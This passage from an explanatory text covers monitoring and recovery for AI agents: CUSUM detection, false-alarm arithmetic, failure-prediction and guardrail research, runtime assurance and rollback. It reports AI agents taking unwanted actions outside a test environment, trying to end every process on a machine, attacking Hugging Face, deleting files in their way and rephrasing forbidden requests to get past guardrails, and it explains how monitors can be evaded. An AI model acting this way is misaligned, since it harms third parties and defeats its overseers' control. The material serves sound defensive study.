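The monitor also needs a definition of expected behaviour. The simplest is a fixed limit, such as no refund above $500 or no more than 40 refunds an hour. Such a limit is easy to understand, but the monitor will miss any fault that stays within it.

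A statistical baseline uses past data to describe what is usual. *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems* (Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of deviation from it. A point anomaly is a single strange value, such as a $4,000 refund from a shop that sells shoes. A contextual anomaly is strange only in its circumstances. For example, 300 refunds in a day may be normal after Christmas but not in a quiet week in March. A collective anomaly is a group of events that each look normal, such as 30 refunds of $49 to 30 accounts that all opened yesterday, so a monitor that checks one refund at a time can't detect it.

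A model of the task sets out which steps may follow which. At the refund desk, an eligibility check must come before a payment, whatever the amount. Engineers can write such rules by hand or have software learn them from past runs. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It estimates the risk that an agent will fail within a set number of steps and produces a map of states and transitions that shows which path led to the warning. It outperformed the best competing method in all 24 combinations of benchmark and time horizon, with average gains of 12.0 to 21.9 percentage points on a score that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

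Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can also cost about as much as running the agent. The cost depends on the monitor, though, and a small model can be much cheaper than the agent it checks.

### The CUSUM test

A single exception to the returns policy is weak evidence of a fault, because a refund desk that works properly also grants some. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up such evidence until there is enough to raise an alarm. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control.

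Suppose that 10% of the agent's refunds are normally exceptions, and that the fault the shop fears would raise this to 50%. The test then works as follows:

1. Set the sum *S* to zero.
2. Score each new refund *x* by ℓ(*x*) = ln[*p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)], where *p*₁ is the probability of seeing such a refund if the fault is present and *p*₀ the probability if it is not. An exception scores ln(0.5/0.1) = +1.61, and an ordinary refund scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59.
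3. Add the score to the sum, but never let the sum fall below zero: ***S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ℓ(*x*ₜ))**.
4. Raise the alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*.
5. After the investigation, set the sum back to zero.

If the sum is at zero and the next four refunds are two exceptions, an ordinary refund and another exception, the sum rises to 1.61 and then 3.22, falls to 2.63, and rises to 4.24. Without the floor at zero, months of normal operation would build up a large negative sum, which a new fault would have to cancel out before the alarm could sound.

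The threshold determines both the false alarms and the delay. While the desk is healthy, the scores pull the sum down on average, and the chance that coincidences carry it from zero up to *h* before it falls back is at most *e*⁻ʰ. The mean time between false alarms is therefore at least about *e*ʰ steps. Once the fault has begun, the sum rises by an average of *I* per step, so it needs about *h*/*I* steps to reach the threshold. Together these give

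**detection delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) ÷ information gained per step.**

The information *I* is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. At this refund desk, *I* is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.5 nats per refund.

If the shop accepts one false alarm per 10,000 refunds, the threshold is ln 10,000 = 9.2 and the delay is about 18 refunds, which is too late if serious harm comes after 10 refunds. Accepting one false alarm per 150 refunds lowers the threshold to 5.0 and the delay to about 10 refunds. Even then, the shop would have no time left to respond, and because 10 is an average, many alarms would come later.

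| Mean time between false alarms | Delay at 0.1 nats per step | Delay at 0.5 nats | Delay at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 steps | 50 steps | 10 steps | 5 steps |
| 10,000 steps | 92 steps | 18 steps | 9 steps |
| 1,000,000 steps | 138 steps | 28 steps | 14 steps |

Cutting the delay from 18 steps to 10 by lowering the threshold produces 67 times as many false alarms. For a desk that handles 1,000 refunds a day, that means almost seven false alarms a day instead of one every ten days. A signal that is twice as informative cuts the delay to 9 steps without any extra false alarms. The shop should therefore look for better evidence before it lowers the threshold. For instance, it could check whether the customer supplied a document to support each exception.

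If the observations are independent and their probabilities under normal and faulty operation are known, no other test with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. But a real agent's steps are not independent. An agent stuck in a loop may produce 20 almost identical steps, and a simple CUSUM would count the same evidence 20 times.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

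Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is faulty, and a monitor catches 95% of faulty runs but also flags 2% of good ones. Among 100,000 runs, 100 are faulty and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 good runs. Of its 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, or about 1 in 22.

If every alarm triggered an automatic shutdown, the shop would stop 21 good runs for each faulty one. Automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if stopping a faulty run saves more than 21 times the cost of a needless stop. If a needless stop costs $5 of staff time, stopping a faulty run has to prevent a loss of more than $105. Automatic shutdown is therefore not worthwhile for a $40 refund, but it is easily justified for a $50,000 transfer.

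If the alarms go to people instead, reviewing all 2,093 at five minutes each takes 174 hours, almost two hours for every real fault. The reviewers are also likely to develop approval fatigue, because there are 21 false alarms for each real one.

The monitor's false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real. A second check on the flagged runs could help. If it had the same error rates as the monitor and its mistakes were independent, it would leave 90 real alarms and 40 false ones. But two similar models that read the same log would probably share many mistakes, as identical sensors in a plant do.

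Showing that a monitor has such a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact statistical bound. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* successful test runs, its developers can be 95% confident that it will correctly stay silent in at least 0.05^(1/*n*) of successful runs. To claim 99%, they need 299 successful test runs without a false alarm. By the same formula, they need about 3,000 to claim 99.9%.

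False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same run repeatedly. Ruan and colleagues give the example of two checks that each let 98% of good runs continue. If the checks stop different runs, 96% of good runs pass both. Fifty independent checks of this quality would stop 64% of good runs. A false-positive rate is therefore meaningful only if readers know whether it applies to a step or to a whole run.

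Industrial plants have a related problem called an alarm flood, which by a common industry benchmark begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes. According to the UK's Health and Safety Executive, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. That is an average of one alarm every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to diagnose a fault.

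One fault can disturb many parts of a plant, so a flood of alarms can occur even if every alarm is correct. Similarly, if a payment system goes down, 200 agents may each report a failed refund. Grouping alarms by probable cause would turn the 200 reports into one, while a more accurate monitor would not help. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving agents more autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a control action chosen in advance and a named person to escalate to. A shop could apply this to its alarms and move any that require no action to a log.

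### Predicting failure from part of a run

In 2026, several research groups tested whether a monitor can predict an agent's failure while the agent is still running. Most of them count a run as failed if the agent doesn't complete its task correctly. Such failures are much more common than the rare faults in the example above.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) monitored agents that repair software. They collected 11 runs for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and kept 100 tasks for testing. Their monitor is a small language model that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. A run can last up to 100 steps, and the monitor raises no alarm in the first 20. The table compares the monitor's results, for an agent that solves about two thirds of the tasks, with those of a simple rule based only on the number of steps.

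| Target share of good runs stopped | Failing runs caught | Alarms that were correct | Failing runs caught by step count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 76.1% | 19.8% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 69.7% | 29.9% |
| 25% | 68.3% | 58.8% | 50.9% |

The monitor added at most 0.6% to the estimated computing cost, and at the 5% setting, stopping runs early saved 20.4% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes). But much of what the monitor catches can also be detected from the length of the run, because failing agents tend to run longer. The high share of correct alarms also depends on how often this agent fails. If only 1 run in 1,000 failed, about 1 in 165 alarms would be correct for a monitor with the same detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate.

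Another approach is to use the model's internal activations. Ruan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of three small models as they crafted items in a text game or shopped in a simulated store. These classifiers could predict failure from the first round of interaction. Classifiers that used only the agent's visible behaviour became informative around the third or fourth round, when more than a third of the runs had already ended. Stopping runs that were predicted to fail, with a target of letting 90% of successful runs continue, saved 24.7% to 60.2% of generated tokens, depending on the model and task. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that sell models don't provide.

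Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, set a harder task. Their monitor has to name the agent responsible and raise the alarm at the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They trained it on about 2,300 runs in coding, mathematics and general tasks. Its step error in locating the mistake was a third of that of the strongest commercial model they tested. However, they created some of the failures by inserting mistakes into good runs, and discarded cases in which the agents recovered. A monitor in real use would see many such recoveries, and each could cause a false alarm.

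Recoveries are a serious problem in long research tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models search the web for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. They used the AUROC to measure how well this confidence predicted failure. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence at the last step reached 0.85 on average. Halfway through a run, no signal exceeded 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70.

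Li and colleagues think this happens because the agents often abandon one line of search for another. On one of the three benchmarks, 86.8% of runs contained at least one such switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four steps. It found the right person at the fifth step and finished at 95% confidence. A monitor that stopped runs below 60% would have stopped this one just before it succeeded.

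### Difficult tasks and failing runs

Some monitors that appear to detect failing runs may only be detecting difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gave every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9 would have an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs, which looks excellent, but it couldn't tell which attempts at either task would fail.

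Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured how common this problem is using datasets in which the same model had tried the same task several times. The table shows their results for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models.

| What the predictor sees | AUROC across all runs | AUROC for the same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
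| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only how often the model fails at the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The usual AUROC hides this because it compares every failed run with every successful one, and more than 99.9% of these pairs come from different tasks or models. Published monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt or ran did no better early in a run. Probes of internal activations also stayed close to chance on two models, with averages of 0.51. This casts doubt on the early signal that Ruan and colleagues found, but doesn't refute it, because they used smaller models and different tasks.

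Failures also seem harder to predict in stronger models. Across 17 models, the AUROC for the same model and task was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. On 67,000 runs by a large coding model, the AUROC stayed at about 0.5 from the second turn to the twentieth. This is only a correlation, since the models differ in more than strength, but it suggests that monitors tested on weak agents may work less well on stronger ones.

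Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then replayed recorded runs with a fixed token budget to find out when stopping a run early would let an agent solve more tasks. A monitor's AUROC for the same model and task had to reach between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on the budget, but early monitors achieved 0.50 to 0.55. These thresholds apply to wasted computing. If a failed run could cause serious harm, a weaker monitor could be worth using because the operator would accept more needless stops, although a monitor at 0.50 is still useless.

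Knowing which tasks are difficult is useful even before a run begins. If a refund agent often mishandles claims that involve two currencies, the shop can send those claims to staff without waiting for signs of trouble.

### Faults that look normal

Comparison with a baseline detects only behaviour that differs measurably from past behaviour, and gradual drift changes behaviour very little at any given time. If the share of exceptions at the refund desk rises from 10% to 12%, each refund provides only 0.002 nats of information about the change. A CUSUM test designed for exactly this change, and set to give one false alarm per 10,000 refunds, would need about 4,400 refunds to detect it.

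The baseline may also drift along with the agent. Many monitors regularly update their baseline to keep seasonal changes from setting off alarms. Suppose the share of exceptions rises by half a percentage point a week, and the monitor compares each week with the average of the previous four. The difference is always 1.25 points, even after a year, when the share has reached 36%. A fixed baseline from a period that staff have checked would reveal the change, but it would raise more false alarms when the business itself changed, so the shop may want to keep both.

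A monitor may miss a novel failure because it measures the wrong thing. The CUSUM test above counts exceptions, so if the agent starts paying correct refunds to the wrong accounts, the share of exceptions stays at 10% and the test never reacts. Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar point out that collecting labelled examples of every kind of anomaly is often impractical, and that models trained on only a few tend to fit those too closely. Methods that learn only what is normal don't need such examples, but they flag anything unusual, including a harmless new product line, so someone else has to decide whether anything is wrong.

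An attacker who controls the refund agent can imitate normal behaviour by keeping the share of exceptions at 10%. The information per step is then zero, and the formula gives an infinite delay whatever the threshold. The shop needs a signal that the attacker can't control, such as a comparison of refunds with the goods that arrived at the warehouse. Limits on the size and number of refunds also help, because they cap the loss even if nobody detects the attack.

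### OpenAI's paused and restored deployment

In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model because it behaved in ways the company's tests had not revealed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Staff were using it on a limited scale and under monitoring when it took unwanted actions, including some outside its test environment.

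Many existing safeguards checked each action separately. In a days-long run, every action can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. This is called a collective anomaly. To catch it, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the entire sequence for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also built new tests from earlier failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs.

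OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. OpenAI gives no figures for detection rates, false alarms or delays, and acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay. The severity ratings may also depend partly on luck. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, but the command timed out before it took effect.

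OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less often. Starting with a low alarm threshold makes sense when a false alarm only pauses a session, because the user can quickly undo the mistake. However, this relies on the judgement of the user, who wants the task finished and may be too willing to dismiss an alarm.

### The Hugging Face incident, from attack to discovery

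In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The following timeline is based on OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that later led to the attack emerges in OpenAI's research environment |
| Weeks before the attack | OpenAI misses several warning signs or fails to act on them |
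| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI discovered its role nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, too late to limit it. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days before OpenAI's discovery. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked to have some credentials revoked and was told they already had been, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

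The detection delay is much longer if the fault began before the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. A more sensitive monitor might have caught the signs that nobody noticed. The company needed someone with a duty to respond to the others, as with the emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored.

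Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July. Their independent analysis therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of the warning signs in May and June, or of the week OpenAI took to discover its role.

In its technical report, OpenAI draws the lesson that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should be independent of one another, just as a plant's safety system is independent of its controller. In a later post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company says the incident added urgency to its work on stronger monitoring at every stage of training.

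## Correcting the process without stopping it

An early alarm can leave enough time to correct a process while it keeps running. Customers of the refund desk would still get their money, and no clerk would have to take over the queue. But this works only if the diagnosis is correct and the rest of the process is sound.

### Six remedies

Remedies differ in how much of the process they change and what damage they can repair. The table starts with the mildest.

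| Remedy | At the refund desk | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the process | The agent pays 4 refunds an hour instead of 40 | Harm that grows with the number of actions |
| Narrow its permissions | The agent can still read orders but can't pay more than $50 | Knowing which permissions the fault uses |
| Replace one action | The agent offers store credit instead of a forbidden cash refund | A safe alternative that still helps the customer |
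| Switch to a simpler controller | A fixed program pays refunds that pass every check and queues the rest | A backup that doesn't share the fault |
| Roll back | Engineers restore the agent's memory from last Tuesday | A clean copy from before the fault began |
| Issue a compensating action | The shop asks a customer to return the money | Cooperation from people outside the shop |

Slowing the process gives people time to work out what else to do. If the agent pays 40 refunds an hour and a clerk needs half an hour to look into an alarm, 20 more refunds go out in the meantime. Slowing the agent to 4 refunds an hour reduces that number to 2.

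An operator can also hold back individual actions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes monitoring at Anthropic that can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert a person. But the monitoring can stall only what it flags. Of 40 specially designed simulated attacks, it missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only 8 in all ten. An operator could also delay every large refund, which would not depend on a monitor flagging it.

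Narrowing an agent's permissions limits the damage even before anyone has found the cause, but it can take away something the agent needs. Two papers report tests of the same defence in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in which an attacker has hidden instructions in data that the agent reads. Before the agent starts, a model reads the task and picks the tools that seem relevant, and the agent can use only those.

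In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), 6.5% of attacks succeeded against this filter. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of its tasks with the filter and 67.1% without any defence. In *NOMOS* (2026), by contrast, 11.8% of attacks succeeded, and completion without an attack fell from 79.2% to 58.3% because the filter had removed tools that the tasks required. That drop amounts to 10 of 48 runs, so its true size is uncertain. In the same test, a gate that checked each call separately stopped every attack and lowered completion by 8.3 percentage points.

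Narrow permissions can also block legitimate actions. In a small banking test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), the agent could pay only people on a list of known payees. The list blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which lowered task completion from 100% to 80%. Both models had already resisted the attack without the list, so it brought hardly any benefit in this test.

### Safe, recovered and resumed

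Blocking a wrong refund makes the desk safe, but a customer with a valid claim is still waiting. The shop recovers the task when that customer gets the right answer, and resumes normal operation once the agent handles new claims with its usual permissions. These stages can be days apart, and a system may never return to its old form.

A robot that stops safely after a failure may still be unable to resume its task. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. If a robot drops a cup and the cup breaks, for example, repeating the grasp won't help, and the robot needs a new plan or a person's assistance.

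A guardrail that blocks every risky action scores well on safety even if the agent finishes nothing. *AgentGuard* (2026) counts a run as successful only if the agent avoids abnormal behaviour, handles the problem that the testers planted, and completes all the legitimate work that remains safe and possible.

### Steering an agent to a safe alternative

The *LedgerAgent* gate rejected a forbidden refund and returned the reason, and the agent then corrected its request. Several groups have since tested this approach, often called steering.

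Check Point, which sells security products, argues that operators should usually steer agents and keep the kill switch as a last resort, the Finnish outlet ETN reports. In its view, an agent hijacked by an attacker should be stopped immediately and automatically. But Check Point considers it much more common for an agent to pursue its task too single-mindedly, for example by deleting files that are in its way. Stopping that agent also ends its useful work, and users may start to bypass a safeguard that interrupts them too often.

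In Check Point's experiments, offering the agent a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as without any safeguard. The company ran these experiments in a research setting, did not test a commercial product, and has an interest in the result.

University researchers report a similar finding in *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026). Their system records the state of the agent and its harness in database tables and tracks where each piece of data came from. If an action breaks a policy, the system returns feedback specific to that policy and situation. At the refund desk, it could reject a payment to an account number that came from a customer's comment and point the agent to the account on file. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did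 with no defence.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each tool call with a procedure that its developers have mathematically proved correct for a given formal policy. After a rejection, the model fixed the call more often when it received feedback than when it received a bare refusal. The software can also compute a permitted alternative without the model, but its developers have tested this only on recorded rejections. The proof doesn't cover the translation of the written policy into formal rules, so if someone leaves out a rule, such as one about sale items, the software will enforce an incomplete policy.

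Steering needs a retry limit. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail can pass a call, block it or return corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. *OSGuard* (2026) ends the run at that point and counts it as a failure. Without a limit, an agent could keep rephrasing a forbidden request until the guardrail let it through. If a guardrail wrongly passes 5% of such requests and its mistakes are independent, the chance that one gets through is 14% after three attempts and 40% after ten.

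A guardrail's effect also depends on what it corrects. According to *RAIL Guard* (2026), rewriting the text of responses reduced their usefulness by 22.3%, while guardrails on tool calls had no measurable effect on task completion. The tool-call guardrails modestly reduced unsafe calls, from 10.6% to 7.1%. In 31 cases where an agent revised its plan after feedback, it never switched to a different unsafe call, but with so few cases, the true rate of such switches could be as high as 9%.

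*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows that such a switch can happen when a gate blocks a call without offering an alternative. In five pairs of runs, an attack succeeded only with the gate in place, because blocking one action led the agent to a different attack. The gate prevented far more attacks than it caused, but its makers could not predict its effect from how well it classified single actions.

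### The Simplex architecture

Sometimes no single replacement action is enough, and a different controller has to take over. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, lets engineers use an advanced controller they can't fully verify. A much simpler backup controller, which they can verify, runs alongside it. A monitor checks the system's state at short intervals and switches to the backup when the system gets too close to an unsafe state.

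Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. Its advantage is that they only have to prove that the monitor and the backup are safe, whatever the advanced controller does. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US Air Force F-16s is a well-known example. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

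The monitor can't wait until the system becomes unsafe. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs

***v*² ÷ 2*a* = 20² ÷ 10 = 40 metres**

to stop. At 30 metres from a wall, the car hasn't hit anything, but a collision is already unavoidable. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe, and here it ends at 40 metres.

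Even a switch at exactly 40 metres would be too late. If the monitor checks every 0.5 seconds and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, the car can travel for 0.8 seconds after passing a check before it starts to brake. At constant speed it covers another 16 metres in that time, so the monitor has to switch at 56 metres. If the advanced controller could also be accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, the car would be going faster when braking began, and the threshold would rise to about 67 metres. The threshold has to allow for the worst thing the advanced controller could do before the backup takes effect.

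The drawback of a larger margin is that the backup will brake for obstacles that the advanced controller would have steered around. Designers can safely reduce the margin by checking more often, speeding up the switch, or giving the backup stronger brakes. They also need a stricter condition for returning to the advanced controller than for switching to the backup. If both switches happen at 67 metres, a car near that threshold may alternate rapidly between controllers.

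As in an industrial plant, the monitor and the backup must not rely on the same sensor as the controller they guard against.

A refund agent has a recoverable region too. While a payment is in the shop's own ten-minute queue, a simple program can cancel it. After that, the shop can't be sure of getting the money back. If cancelling takes up to a minute, the monitor has to raise the alarm within nine minutes of the payment entering the queue.

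### From Refusal to Recovery

Engineers can calculate a car's braking distance, but they have no such formula for most situations in which AI agents work. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, which they call ReGuard, to estimate the recoverable region from text descriptions and choose the recovery action.

The method starts with a failure margin, ℓ(*s*), which measures how far the state *s* of the world is from failure. A negative margin means failure. For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart.

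The safety value function then gives the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best from now on:

***V*(*z*) = max over policies [ min over time ℓ(*s*ₜ) ].**

Here *z* is the agent's own representation of the situation, built from what it has observed and done so far. If *V* is zero or more, some course of action avoids failure. If it is negative, none does. A related function, *Q*(*z*, *a*), gives the value if the agent first takes action *a* and then does its best. ReGuard uses it both to monitor the agent and to correct it:

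1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The monitor estimates *Q* for that action.
3. If *Q* is positive, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action with the highest *Q*.

ReGuard learns *Q* by training in a simulator. The value of an action is roughly the smaller of the margin immediately afterwards and the best value still achievable from there. A discount factor gives the distant future slightly less weight so that training settles on stable values.

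One of the simulated shopping tasks shows why an agent needs to look ahead. The cart held seven items worth $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. The first two columns follow a run by Llama-3.1-8B, an unprotected language model. The last column shows the cheapest cart the agent could still have reached, calculated from the prices.

| Item removed | Cart total | Lowest total still possible |
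|---|---|---|
| None yet | $469.89 | $31.46 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

The third removal lowered the total, but it meant the agent would miss its target by at least 99 cents however it used its two remaining removals. A monitor that tracked only the cart total would have shown steady progress. ReGuard removed a different set of items and finished at $40.94. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded on seven of eight starting carts, while three Llama models each succeeded on four or five. Eight carts are too few to separate these results reliably.

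The driving experiment provides stronger evidence. A language model steered a simulated car past obstacles using only a text description of the scene. In the table below, each guardrail chose every action.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another model's judgement of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
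| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the guardrail that had access to the car's true state, even though it has only about a billion parameters. The two GPT models had no special training for the task and are no longer current, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the best models could do now.

Pandya and colleagues then used guardrails to protect three other language models. The guardrails intervened only when they detected danger. The researchers compared ReGuard with LlamaGuard, a safety classifier they had retrained for driving. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it raised an alarm. A real car would have kept moving and still needed steering. LlamaGuard's success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected models.

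Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard did not help much, even when that policy drove well by itself. LlamaGuard had learned to recognise whether the next action would cause a crash, but not whether it would make a later crash unavoidable, so the car often could no longer recover by the time LlamaGuard raised an alarm. ReGuard reached the goal most often with all three models because it was trained jointly on when to intervene and how to recover.

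In the last setting, the guardrail advised a driver simulated by another language model. The guardrail received the correct steering action in advance, so the experiment mainly tested whether it could word the advice persuasively. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a simulated driver who followed advice only if it sounded urgent, they rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The guardrail intervened in 62% of time steps with the first driver and 72% with the second, which few human drivers would tolerate.

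ReGuard's monitor detected the danger in only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback would have failed. It overestimated what the fallback could do, so it sometimes intervened too late. Pandya and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a simulator with reliable information about harm, which many tasks for AI agents lack. They trained each guardrail for a fixed definition of safety and leave open how it could adapt to users who want different limits.

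### Insulin pumps that stop early and restart

Insulin pumps provide field evidence for combining early detection with a narrow automatic remedy. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar until a person becomes confused or loses consciousness. As *Utility and precision evidence of technology* explains, older systems suspended insulin when blood sugar reached a set low level. Newer ones use the trend to predict a low and suspend delivery before it happens. The pump pauses insulin delivery while the overall treatment continues.

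The PROLOG trial, which Forlenza and colleagues published in 2018, tested a predictive system called Basal-IQ at home. It included 103 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 6 to 72. Each used the same type of pump and sensor for two three-week periods, one with automatic suspension and one without, in random order. The software predicted blood sugar 30 minutes ahead, suspended insulin if the predicted value was below 80 mg/dL, and resumed delivery once blood sugar began to rise.

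Participants spent a median of 2.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL with suspension and 3.2% without it, or about 37 minutes a day instead of 46. Average blood sugar was the same in both periods, and *Lost in Translation* also notes that the system reduced low blood sugar without a rebound to high levels. Participants could see and respond to sensor readings in both periods, so the trial in effect compared an automatic remedy with a handoff. The automatic remedy did better, though the gain was modest and participants knew which system they were using.

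Suspending insulin delivery works best when insulin is the cause of the low blood sugar. *Performance of a predictive algorithm in sensor-augmented pump therapy* reports experiments that lowered blood sugar in different ways. When the cause was an extra dose of insulin, predictive suspension raised the average lowest blood sugar from about 60 to 67 mg/dL. When the cause was exercise, it rose from about 61 to 63 mg/dL, which could be due to chance. Suspension can't remove insulin already in the body or supply sugar.

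*Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* lists high blood sugar and ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of acids in the blood, among the risks of suspending insulin delivery for a long time. Designers therefore restrict how long a suspension can last. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, Medtronic's MiniMed 640G resumes the programmed dose after two hours at most if the user does nothing. This limits the harm if a faulty sensor triggers the suspension.

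Device makers funded five of the 11 studies in the systematic review and gave in-kind support to three others. Ten of the 11 were randomised trials, however, and their main outcome, time with low blood sugar, is easy to measure.

### Checkpoints and rollback

Engineers can often restore software to an exact earlier state, which doctors can't do with a patient. A checkpoint is a saved copy of that state. For an AI agent, it should include the agent's memory, its position in the task, and the files and records it can change. Operators also need a log of every action that reached an outside system, because restoring the checkpoint won't undo those actions.

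A rollback has to restore a checkpoint from before the fault began, which may be long before the alarm. Hourly checkpoints that the shop keeps for two days can't undo drift that takes a week to notice. Rolling back also discards the correct work done since the checkpoint. If the shop restores last Tuesday's order database, it loses all genuine orders placed since then unless staff can re-enter them from another record.

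Rolling back only part of a task avoids some of the repeated work but can create contradictions. Suppose an agent enters the wrong address in an order, and the warehouse has shipped the parcel by the time anyone notices. If the agent goes back to the address step and runs everything again, the customer may get two parcels. *DART* (2026) allows a partial rollback only when it doesn't conflict with later work that others already rely on. In its tests, this repeated less work than a complete rerun, and a safety audit in five fields found no unsafe rollbacks among those the method allowed. The paper concludes that saved checkpoints are necessary but not sufficient for a sound recovery.

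An undo function can also make it safer to try repairs. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of AI agents that find and repair faults in cloud services. The system treats each attempted repair as a transaction. If a repair makes the service worse, an undo agent reverses the changes and the system can try a different one. No completed attempt may leave the service worse than it was before, a property the paper calls transactional no-regression.

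The guarantee depends on demanding conditions. Every command needs a reliable undo, no other agent may change the service at the same time, and each attempt must have a limited number of commands because the service can get worse during an attempt. On two benchmarks of simulated cloud faults, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents. Knight Capital's staff tried a repair without such a safeguard and spread the fault from one server to all eight.

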